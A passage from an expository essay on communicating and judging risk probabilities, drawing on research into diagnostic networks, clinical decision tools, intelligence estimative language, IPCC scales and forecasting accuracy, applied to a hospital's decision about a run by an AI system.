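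A doctor using the second program who treats everyone whose reported probability is above 50% would leave half of the patients untreated, although each has a 70% chance of being ill. The Brier score does distinguish the two programs, at 0.21 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a proper scoring rule. They also say that errors which don't harm the diagnosis shouldn't harm the decision, but this example shows that such errors can lead to worse treatment decisions.

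In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) also object to averaging the probability of the true diagnosis. They tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found some more sensitive to rough probabilities than earlier work had suggested.

A probability of exactly zero is especially dangerous, because no amount of later evidence can raise it. In Stanford University's *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, wrongly assigned zeros led to misdiagnosis in 10% of cases. An argument-based system carries the same danger when someone wrongly marks an argument as conclusive ("−−").

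Diagnosis may also tolerate errors unusually well, because several findings point to one cause and a mistake about one of them often has little effect. Henrion and colleagues expect predictions to be more sensitive to errors. In the hospital's estimate, for instance, the probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of three stages. If each were double its true value, the result would be eight times too high. The noise in the experiments was also random, whereas a developer's errors may all favour release.

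### Categories such as "likely" and "unlikely"

Some programs keep Bayes' theorem but replace its exact inputs with categories. *Qualitative Probability versus Quantitative Probability in Clinical Diagnosis* (Chard, 1991) simulated the symptoms of a pelvic infection and compared exact probabilities with systems of two or three categories. The categories were virtually as good for conditions with a prior probability of at least 20%, but conditions at 3% or less disappeared completely.

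Categories based on powers of ten have the opposite weakness. Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) tested them on diagnosing why a car won't start, in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from 1994. The program put every probability into a band, such as 10–100%, 1–10% or 0.1–1%, and treated the faults in the most plausible band as equally likely. Over 116 test cases with nine named faults, it did as well as exact calculation when faults were rare. The original faults had an average prior probability of 0.036%. When the researchers raised this average, the bands still worked at about 3% but did much worse at 9%. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, also found that the bands put faults in the same order as exact probabilities in the one example they examined.

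The two experiments agree if we account for where their categories are divided. "Likely" and "unlikely" divide the scale near the middle, so a 3% risk and a 0.01% risk get the same label. Powers of ten separate those two risks but put 15% and 90% in the same band. Since serious harm from an AI system is usually assumed to be rare, a safety scale needs its divisions near zero. Even powers of ten may be too wide for a close decision. The hospital's estimate of 0.23% and its threshold of 0.2% both fall between 0.1% and 1%.

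### Formulas against expert judgment

The comparisons so far were between programs, but in practice the alternative to a formula is often an expert who forms an overall impression of the evidence. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

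In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas and other fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The gap remained when the experts were experienced, and experts did relatively worse when they also had information from an interview.

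A formula doesn't need carefully calculated weights to do this. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) looked at formulas that simply put each sign on a common scale and add them up. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so higher is better.

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, then tested on new cases |
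|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon staff's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights twice. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, a problem equal weights avoid. The exact weights also often make little difference. If two uncorrelated signs vary equally, a score that counts one of them double has a correlation of 0.95 with a score that counts both the same. If the signs have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.98.

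Dawes also describes a study of 193 patients who had died of Hodgkin's disease. Doctors had graded several features of each patient's biopsy and then judged the overall severity of the disease. The overall judgments had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own grades did predict it, so the doctors had looked at the right features but combined them poorly.

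Adding up signs with equal weights is very close to counting reasons, so the research on formulas is poor evidence that numbers work better than arguments. It is better evidence for choosing a rule in advance and applying it to every case, whether the rule multiplies probabilities or counts points. On this evidence, the weakest method for a safety reviewer is to list the reasons and then call the case "adequate" from a general impression.

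Equal weights work only when somebody already knows which signs matter and whether each one is good or bad. Admissions tutors know that about grades, but it is less clear for AI agents. For example, a model that mentions it may be in a test could be alert or deceptive. The total also gives only a ranking. To turn seven points out of ten into a probability of harm, one would need outcomes for many earlier systems with the same score.

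Meehl himself described when to overrule a formula. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, that fact is enough to overrule the prediction, even though the formula doesn't account for broken legs. In argumentation theory, the broken leg is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the inference from his past habits to what he will do tonight. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, or they would do better against formulas than they do.

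### Prescribing with and without reasons

An accurate tool is of little use if doctors ignore or misunderstand its results. Fox's group in London helped test two of its argument-based tools with British family doctors, known as general practitioners (GPs).

CAPSULE suggested drugs by collecting arguments for and against each one. Robert Walton and colleagues tested it with 42 GPs in Oxfordshire (*Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, 1997). The doctors prescribed for 36 cases based on real consultations. For some cases they saw an alphabetical list of drugs, for others a short list of the drugs CAPSULE suggested, and for the rest a short list with CAPSULE's reasons available.

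| What the doctor saw | Cases in which the doctor passed over a cheaper, equally effective drug (median) | Match with experts' advice (median score) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list | 50% | 6.0 |
| Preferred drugs | 36% | 6.8 |
| Preferred drugs, with reasons available | 35% | 6.7 |

The recommendations improved prescribing, but adding the reasons produced no measurable further improvement. The doctors may not have opened the explanations often, and they may have trusted the list partly because they knew it was based on reasons. Reasons might also matter more when the advice is wrong. Still, the result is disappointing for those who expected that showing doctors the arguments would improve their choices, because this is the most direct test of that idea.

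### RAGs, Cyrillic and pen and paper

*Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 2000) is the closest thing to a trial of arguments versus probabilities. It compared RAGs, a program that adds up points for and against a raised genetic risk of breast cancer, with Cyrillic, which calculates the risk as a number, and with pen and paper.

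The researchers invited 100 GPs in Buckinghamshire, of whom 41 agreed, and used the first 36. Each doctor handled 18 invented patients, six with each method, and the researchers balanced the order so that growing experience with the task would not favour any method. The doctor had to draw the family tree and decide whether to look after the woman in the practice (low risk), send her to a breast unit (moderate risk) or send her to a genetics clinic (high risk). A panel of three specialists had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

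| Median result | RAGs | Cyrillic | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate family trees, out of 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Time per case | 178 seconds | 203 seconds | 124 seconds |

The median difference between RAGs and Cyrillic was 2.5 decisions out of six (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.0), which is very large for a study of this kind. Cyrillic's advantage over pen and paper was only 0.5 decisions and could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Of the 36 doctors, 33 preferred RAGs overall.

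Both programs relied on the same statistical model of how breast cancer runs in families, and Parsons and colleagues had found that they put patients into the same three risk groups. The difference therefore came from how doctors responded to what the programs showed them, not from RAGs assessing risk more accurately.

RAGs gave the doctor advice on what to do, while Cyrillic gave only a number. Emery and colleagues consider this the most important difference, and they describe their study as a comparison of ordinary care, numerical risk and specific management advice. They found that a number wasn't enough to help the GPs decide unless it was extreme. In the terms used for the hospital, Cyrillic supplied a probability without a decision threshold, and only three of the 36 doctors had the referral guidelines in their consulting rooms.

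RAGs was also easier to use. Its designers had made it for GPs and revised it after an earlier study with them, whereas Cyrillic was a tool for geneticists. RAGs labelled each relative, made mistakes easier to correct and prompted doctors for all the information the calculation needed. To use Cyrillic, doctors had to know how cousins and great-aunts are related to a patient, and some did not. Some of the wrong decisions with Cyrillic may therefore have come from errors in the family trees rather than difficulty with numbers.

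The doctors rarely went against RAGs, and most of their remaining mistakes came from typing in the wrong data. It is hard to tell whether they weighed the arguments on the screen or simply followed the advice. When Emery and colleagues asked what an ideal program should provide, the doctors put accurate referral advice first, then family trees, then explanations and evidence. Together with CAPSULE, this suggests that most of the programs' effect came from the recommendation. Several of the researchers, including Emery, had helped to build RAGs. The patients were invented, so the study can't show how many real women would have received better care.

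In a fairer test, Cyrillic would have shown a line such as "Risk 22%; refer to a genetics clinic above 20%" (the figures are invented) on a screen as simple as that of RAGs. That version might well have matched RAGs. The study is good evidence that a probability on its own helps busy non-specialists very little, but weak evidence that arguments help them more than probabilities do.

### Doctors with newer AI systems

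Later studies separated the number from the explanation more cleanly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. An AI system scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some clinicians also saw the score explained by coloured patches over the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced it.

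| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Scores from a normal model | +2.9 percentage points |
| The same, with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Scores from a deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| The same, with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model made systematic mistakes, such as giving older patients a high score for pneumonia. Explanations should help most with such a model, since they could reveal that it was relying on something irrelevant, but they reduced the harm by only about 2 points, which could have been chance. However, these explanations were coloured patches marking the areas that influenced the model. They are a poor substitute for an argument because they contain no claim that a doctor could dispute.

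Language models can write out their reasons. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult questions about managing patients. Those who could consult GPT-4, which newer models have since far surpassed, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources. Since GPT-4 supplied facts, advice and reasons together, we can't credit the improvement to any one of them.

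*Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* uses a design closer to CAPSULE's, with simulated patients in a large London teaching hospital. One group of prescribers had the hospital's guidelines as static documents, another had them in an app arranged by body system, and the third could question a language model that gave its clinical reasons and linked them to the guidelines. No group received probabilities. The language model also made the guidelines quicker to search, so a better result for the third group might not come from the reasons.

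None of these studies gave one group of doctors reasons and another group probabilities while keeping the advice and the software the same, so they change little about what older research suggested. Jabbour and colleagues do add the worrying finding that a bad model can mislead clinicians more than a good one helps them. To settle the question, a trial would need to give every doctor the same recommendation, with reasons for some, a probability and its threshold for others, and both for the rest. It would also need to include wrong recommendations, because following good advice takes no judgment and a safety reviewer's main task is to notice bad advice.

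## How readers understand words, ranges and numbers

A probability is useful to a decision-maker only if they understand it as the writer meant it. In March 1951, American intelligence officers reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked one of the officers, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind.

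In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls telling the official that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. The lowest odds were about 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20, so they had approved the same phrase while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely. It was their office's twenty-ninth report of this kind, and Kent wondered how often this had happened before.

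Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that gave common words a numerical meaning. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided their information wasn't good enough to support that many. The final version had five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. The chart had no term for 15%, or for anything below 2%. Kent wanted to keep "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

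Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer worked on it. Kent admitted this and deplored it. Later experiments support the poets on this point, but they also suggest printing the number as a remedy.

Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article. They chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 percentage points of the most common one. Only 16 of the 41 expressions met this standard.

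| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Answers for "serious possibility" ranged from roughly 25% to 95%. Policy officers usually gave lower figures than analysts. For example, "highly likely" most often meant 90% to analysts and 80% to policy officers. "Serious possibility" was an exception, at 60% for analysts and 70% for policy officers, so the policy officer Kent spoke to could easily have read the phrase as higher than Kent meant, rather than lower. People who disliked putting numbers on words probably didn't return the questionnaire, so the real disagreement may have been wider.

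People disagree about which of some phrases expresses a higher probability. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* analyses a large online quiz in which people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely.

### Two official scales

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale much like Kent's, set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a similar scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both scales have seven terms.

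| ICD 203 term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

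An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The ICD 203 ranges are adjacent, while most of the IPCC's overlap. Anything "very unlikely" in a climate report is also "unlikely", so a reader who sees "unlikely" has to guess whether the authors had a reason not to use the stronger term. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give a more precise range or a full probability distribution instead of these terms when they have enough information.

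ICD 203 has a second set of seven terms for the same ranges, in which "remote" replaces "almost no chance" and "probable" replaces "likely". ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets in one report, because readers might think "likely" and "probable" mean different things.

### Why confidence has its own scale

A long series of mistakes and complaints led to ICD 203's rule against stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, according to NIU. A 2002 report on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction gave confidence levels without explaining them, and its conclusions were badly wrong. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The agencies then used confidence levels more often, but they disagreed about what the levels meant, and senior readers complained that they couldn't understand them.

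In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to put confidence and likelihood in separate statements. He took confidence to mean mainly how much analysts trust their sources. The 2015 version of ICD 203 made separate statements the rule.

In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried a system in which analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The CIA's history of the period describes this as an "experiment", and the DIA soon dropped it. By 2015, the DIA was telling its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood.

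IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. From these ratings they assign one of five levels of confidence, which Mastrandrea and colleagues say readers should not interpret as a probability. Authors should normally use a likelihood term only when their confidence is high or very high. So when a climate report calls an event "unlikely", there should be good evidence for that probability, whereas an intelligence analyst may use the word with little evidence. The IPCC's rule protects readers from guesses, but it would leave a hospital manager with no probability to compare with a threshold whenever the evidence is thin. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, also mentions criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

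Readers can confuse probability with confidence even when a report states them in separate sentences. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested 41 intelligence analysts and a much larger number of people without intelligence experience. In both groups, confidence terms moved the centre of the range of probabilities that readers found plausible more than they changed its width. Lower confidence should widen that range and leave its centre roughly where it was. A safety reviewer who writes "harm is unlikely (low confidence)" may therefore lead one reader to a higher probability and another to a lower one, when the reviewer meant only that the evidence was poor.

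### Putting the number beside the word

The psychologist Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understands the IPCC's probability phrases. Volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and said what probability each one conveyed. Some saw only the phrase, some could also consult the panel's table of meanings, and others saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]".

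With words alone, readers gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Readers of a safety report who did the same would overestimate small dangers and underestimate near-certain ones. Answers also varied widely between readers, partly according to their politics and their views on climate change. When the sentence included the numerical range as well as the words, answers were closer to the official meaning and readers distinguished better between the terms. The researchers later repeated the comparison with 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages and found much the same pattern.

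Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range appears beside the term. In an online experiment with 924 people, Wintle and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms. Answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time when readers saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed the word in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not substantially improve the results. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this scoring method was too strict, but they found much the same differences with fairer measures. A glossary at the front of a safety report is therefore much less effective than putting the numbers in the sentence.

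When a probability is given as a number, adding a word for it may be unnecessary. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in another experiment, with 1,202 people. Numbers led to better agreement than words alone, with or without words alongside them, but adding the words brought no further improvement.

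These experiments somewhat overstate the benefit of numbers. They count an answer as right if it matches the official range, so a reader who has just seen "5–20%" only has to copy it. Copying the range doesn't show that the reader can use it. The doctors who used Cyrillic could read its percentages but still sent many patients to the wrong place.

Writers who must use words for probabilities can choose better ranges for them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked people how well different probabilities fit each term and built scales from the answers. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence. This approach works only for probabilities that people distinguish in everyday language. Wark's respondents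 could choose only multiples of 10%, and few people have separate everyday words for one chance in a thousand and one in a million.

### Side effects and severe outcomes

Medicine leaflets have words for such small risks, but patients don't interpret them the way European guidelines define them. Under the guidelines, a "common" side effect affects 1–10% of patients, an "uncommon" one 0.1–1%, a "rare" one 0.01–0.1% and a "very rare" one less than 0.01%.

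Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry gave information about one side effect, in words or in numbers, to 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering drugs (*Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, 2004).

| Side effect | What patients saw | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common" | 34.2% |
| Constipation | 2.5% | 8.1% |
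| Pancreatitis | "Rare" | 18% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 2.1% |

Numbers greatly reduced the errors but didn't remove them. Patients who saw 0.04% gave an average estimate about fifty times too high. A few very high answers can pull up an average of small numbers, so most patients may have been closer, and some may have had reasons to think their own risk was above average. Still, patients evidently don't always understand a tiny percentage without an explanation. Patients who saw words instead of numbers also viewed the medicine more negatively, which could lead some to stop taking a drug they need.

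The seriousness of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, found that people took a doctor's "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia. Many assumed that the doctor was softening bad news. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag (2003), whose work Mastrandrea and colleagues cite, warned that readers may instead underestimate the danger of a severe outcome, because people tend to choose stronger words for more serious events and readers may discount those words. Whether readers adjust a word up or down probably depends on whether they expect the writer to be tactful or alarmist. They may therefore interpret "unlikely" differently in a report on lost appointments than in a report on deaths.

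Words also lead readers towards a conclusion. Kent noticed that an analyst who thinks a serious event has a 30% chance should call it "improbable" according to Kent's own chart, which would sound far more reassuring than the analyst intended. Numbers have this problem too. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that authors give both.

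### Do numbers look too certain?

The main objection to numbers is that they look more certain than they are. Mark Lowenthal warns in a leading intelligence textbook that they convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". Dhami (2018) cites a study of Canadian analysts who shared this worry. They also found it hard to work out a figure when their knowledge was incomplete, and they feared that managers would use the figures to score them. That fear is understandable, but people who rely on the analysts have reason to want numbers because they make it possible to check the analysts' accuracy.

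Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested predictions based on the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If the objection is right, decision-makers who see numbers should be more willing to act, or should react more strongly to good and bad news, and should be less inclined to wait for more information.

The main group of professionals was 208 students at the US National War College, mostly military officers with some civilian officials. Each read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. They saw the probabilities either in words or as percentages, chosen at random. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. Another 199 professionals on a second military course judged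 only the hostage rescue, and 1,458 members of the public judged all three proposals online.

| Group | Change in support with numbers instead of words | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 208 professionals, three proposals | −0.10 points | Yes (p = 0.49) |
| 199 professionals, hostage rescue | −0.81 points | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| 1,458 members of the public, three proposals | −0.45 points | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |

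None of the three predictions held. Numbers didn't make people readier to act or make good options look better. People who saw numbers were more willing to wait for information. In the second group of professionals, the average rating for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Greater willingness to wait would help at the hospital, where a rehearsal takes few resources, but a hostage may die while officials gather more information.

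The numbers may have made readers more cautious simply because they described a worse plan than the words did. To make the two versions match, Friedman and colleagues converted each word to a figure near the middle of its band on a seven-step scale, so "very likely" became 80%, "likely" became 65% and "unlikely" became 35%. But they also cite earlier research in which people typically read these words as 85%, 69% and 16%. In the hostage rescue, the numerical version gave a 65% chance that the hostages were there and an 80% chance of saving them if so, or 52% overall. Someone who read the words in the usual way would get about 59%. The risk of harming civilians was 35% in numbers, but about 16% in the usual reading of "unlikely". A picture of the scale beside the words should have reduced this difference, but the experiments on tables and tooltips suggest that many people ignore such aids.

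Both versions also told readers that the judgments were subjective and the information incomplete. The experiment is therefore good evidence that numbers with a plain warning don't make readers recklessly confident, but weaker evidence about a percentage shown without one, such as on a dashboard.

### The cost to the people who write the numbers

Friedman and colleagues also asked people to estimate probabilities. The 208 professionals and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Five questions were forecasts, and the rest already had factual answers. About half the people used percentages, and the others used seven verbal terms.

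The researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven bands as the verbal answers so that they could score the two fairly. They then replaced every answer in a band, verbal or numerical, with the average percentage people had given in that band for that question. With this method, professionals who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. The gap for the public was 11%.

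The size of the gap depends on how the words are interpreted. For professionals, it fell to 8% when the researchers used the ICD 203 ranges and to 6% when they used typical interpretations from earlier research. It remained statistically significant in both cases.

Overconfidence accounted for the gap. Professionals who used numbers gave answers averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The verbal scale may have made answers less extreme, because someone with a little doubt would write "90%" or "95%" in numbers but might choose "very likely" in words, which can mean as little as 80%. The least accurate people accounted for most of the gap. Among people with better than average scores, accuracy did not differ significantly between words and numbers.

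This is a real drawback, but a safety team can reduce it with training. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. The people in the 2017 experiment had no such training and little reason to work hard at trivia questions about Russia's economy. Those questions also provide little evidence about very small probabilities, where the drawback could be larger. An overconfident reviewer who writes 0.01% instead of 0.5% changes the figure by less than half a percentage point but makes the danger look fifty times smaller.

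### What the scales can tell the hospital

Most official words are far too coarse for the hospital's decision, which turns on a threshold of 0.2%.

| Scale | Relevant terms | What they settle at a threshold of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | No term covers a risk low enough to pass |
| IPCC | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | Nothing, because the threshold is inside the range |
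| European medicine leaflets | "Uncommon", 0.1–1%; "rare", 0.01–0.1% | "Rare" passes; "uncommon" settles nothing |

Suppose a reviewer who must use ICD 203's terms thinks the risk is 0.05%, well below the threshold. The closest term is "almost no chance". A manager who looks it up will see that it means at least 1%, five times the threshold, and refuse the run. A manager who doesn't look it up will probably take the phrase in its ordinary sense and allow the run, and would do the same if the reviewer had used the phrase for a risk of 3%.

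The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", does include the hospital's range, but it covers very different risks. At 0.02%, the hospital would gain about 0.9 units on average from the clean-up, while at 0.9% it would lose about 3.5. Of the three scales, only the medicine scale could be used to clear an action at this threshold, but patients misread its words by a factor of hundreds. On that scale, the hospital's current estimate of 0.23% is "uncommon", a term that covers risks on both sides of the threshold.

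Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors put a narrower range beside a word when their evidence justifies one. With today's evidence, the hospital's reviewer could write "exceptionally unlikely (0.075–0.6%; best single estimate 0.23%; refuse above 0.2%)". The manager would see that the estimate is slightly above the threshold but the range extends below it, so a rehearsal might change the decision. If the rehearsal went well, the range would fall to 0.02–0.06% and the clean-up could go ahead, although the reviewer would use the words "exceptionally unlikely" in both reports.

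## What forecasting and intelligence analysis found about accuracy

Writing "0.23%" helps the hospital only if the reviewer can tell a risk of 0.23% from one of 0.1% or 1%. Many foreign policy experts doubt that anyone can make such fine distinctions about complicated events. Lowenthal, whose textbook warns about false precision, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". If these experts are right, rounding forecasts into a few broad categories should not make them less accurate, and might improve accuracy by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

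Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in tournaments run between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The project's 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters".

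Friedman and colleagues treated each verbal system as dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into categories. Phrases like "we judge that" make two categories, because the reader can infer only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. Analysts often use confidence as if it were probability, so low, moderate and high confidence make three. ICD 203 has seven unequal categories, and an alternative scale has seven equal ones. The researchers replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category, so with three categories both 70% and 95% became 83.3%. The table shows the average percentage by which this raised the Brier score, where a higher score is worse.

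| | All forecasters | Untrained, alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Seven ICD 203 categories | +0.7% | +0.5% | +0.8% | +6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | +1.9% | +0.5% | +3.3% | +40.4% |
| Three categories | +11.8% | +5.9% | +17.8% | +236% |
| Two categories | +31.4% | +15.0% | +48.6% | +562% |

This is strong evidence against writing "we judge that" and against replacing probabilities with confidence levels. The case against a scale like ICD 203 is much weaker, since a 0.7% increase in a score of 0.153 is only about 0.001.

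The superforecasters' figures look dramatic partly because their scores were often close to zero. A forecaster who assigns a 2% probability to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories, makes the score about twelve times as high, although both forecasts were very good. Rounding to the ICD 203 categories reduced the best forecasters' accuracy less than rounding to seven equal categories did, probably because the lowest and highest ICD 203 categories are narrow.

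### Extreme and short-term forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precision helps only with easy questions, where forecasters can safely say 1% or 99%. They measured how much accuracy forecasts lost when rounded into seven equal categories, separately for each part of the probability scale. The results are the same near 0% and near 100%, because a 5% forecast that something will happen is also a 95% forecast that it won't.

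| Original forecast | All forecasters: average | All forecasters: median | Superforecasters: average | Superforecasters: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | +3.4% | −0.5% | +85.8% | +32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | +4.3% | +3.7% | +16.2% | +12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | +2.3% | +2.2% | +7.0% | +4.1% |
| 43–56% | +1.3% | +1.1% | +1.8% | +1.0% |

Rounding made forecasts worse even in the middle of the scale, so there is a difference between Lowenthal's 6-in-10 and 7-in-10. But the top row matters most for safety, and it gives the least support to precise numbers. For forecasters as a whole, rounding extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question. With a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes much more, the median improvement was 7.5%. These forecasters claimed near-certainty too readily, and 19% of all the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%.

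Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that, in a related paper, the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This appears to depend on the forecaster. In the table, superforecasters gained most from precision at the extremes, while ordinary forecasters gained little or nothing there.

People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues excluded the easiest forecasts, those made in the last two weeks with probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95%. They divided the remaining forecasts into three equal groups by how far ahead they looked, and found generally consistent results in all three. The data contain no forecasts that looked several years ahead. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes an earlier study in which experts made forecasts up to five years ahead from 1988, on questions such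 as whether apartheid would end peacefully. The experts often struggled to do better than simple statistical models, or even chance.

### Rounding a number and asking for one

These results seem to conflict with the 2017 experiment, in which national security professionals who answered in percentages were less accurate than those who answered in words, because the two studies measured different things. The 2017 experiment randomly assigned people to use words or numbers, so it measured the effect of asking for a number. In the tournament, everyone gave numbers and the researchers rounded them afterwards. The tournament result shows that the numbers contained information that words would have lost, but it can't show that having to give a number improved people's thinking.

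The findings are also compatible. In the 2017 experiment, giving numbers made people less accurate because their answers were too extreme, and ordinary tournament forecasters gained least from precision in their extreme forecasts. An organisation that starts asking for percentages should therefore expect some overconfidence at first, especially near zero. Staying with words would lose information, but the organisation would need training and feedback to get the full benefit of numbers.

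### A record of Canadian intelligence forecasts

The tournament forecasts came from volunteers, not intelligence analysts, and had no influence on policy. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts put a numerical probability beside most of their forecasts, choosing from nine values on a scale from 0 to 10. They removed these numbers from the finished reports.

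The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 included numerical probabilities. Two outside experts tried to determine what had happened in each case. They could not reach a clear answer for about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because the forecasts were too vague or the outcomes too mixed. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

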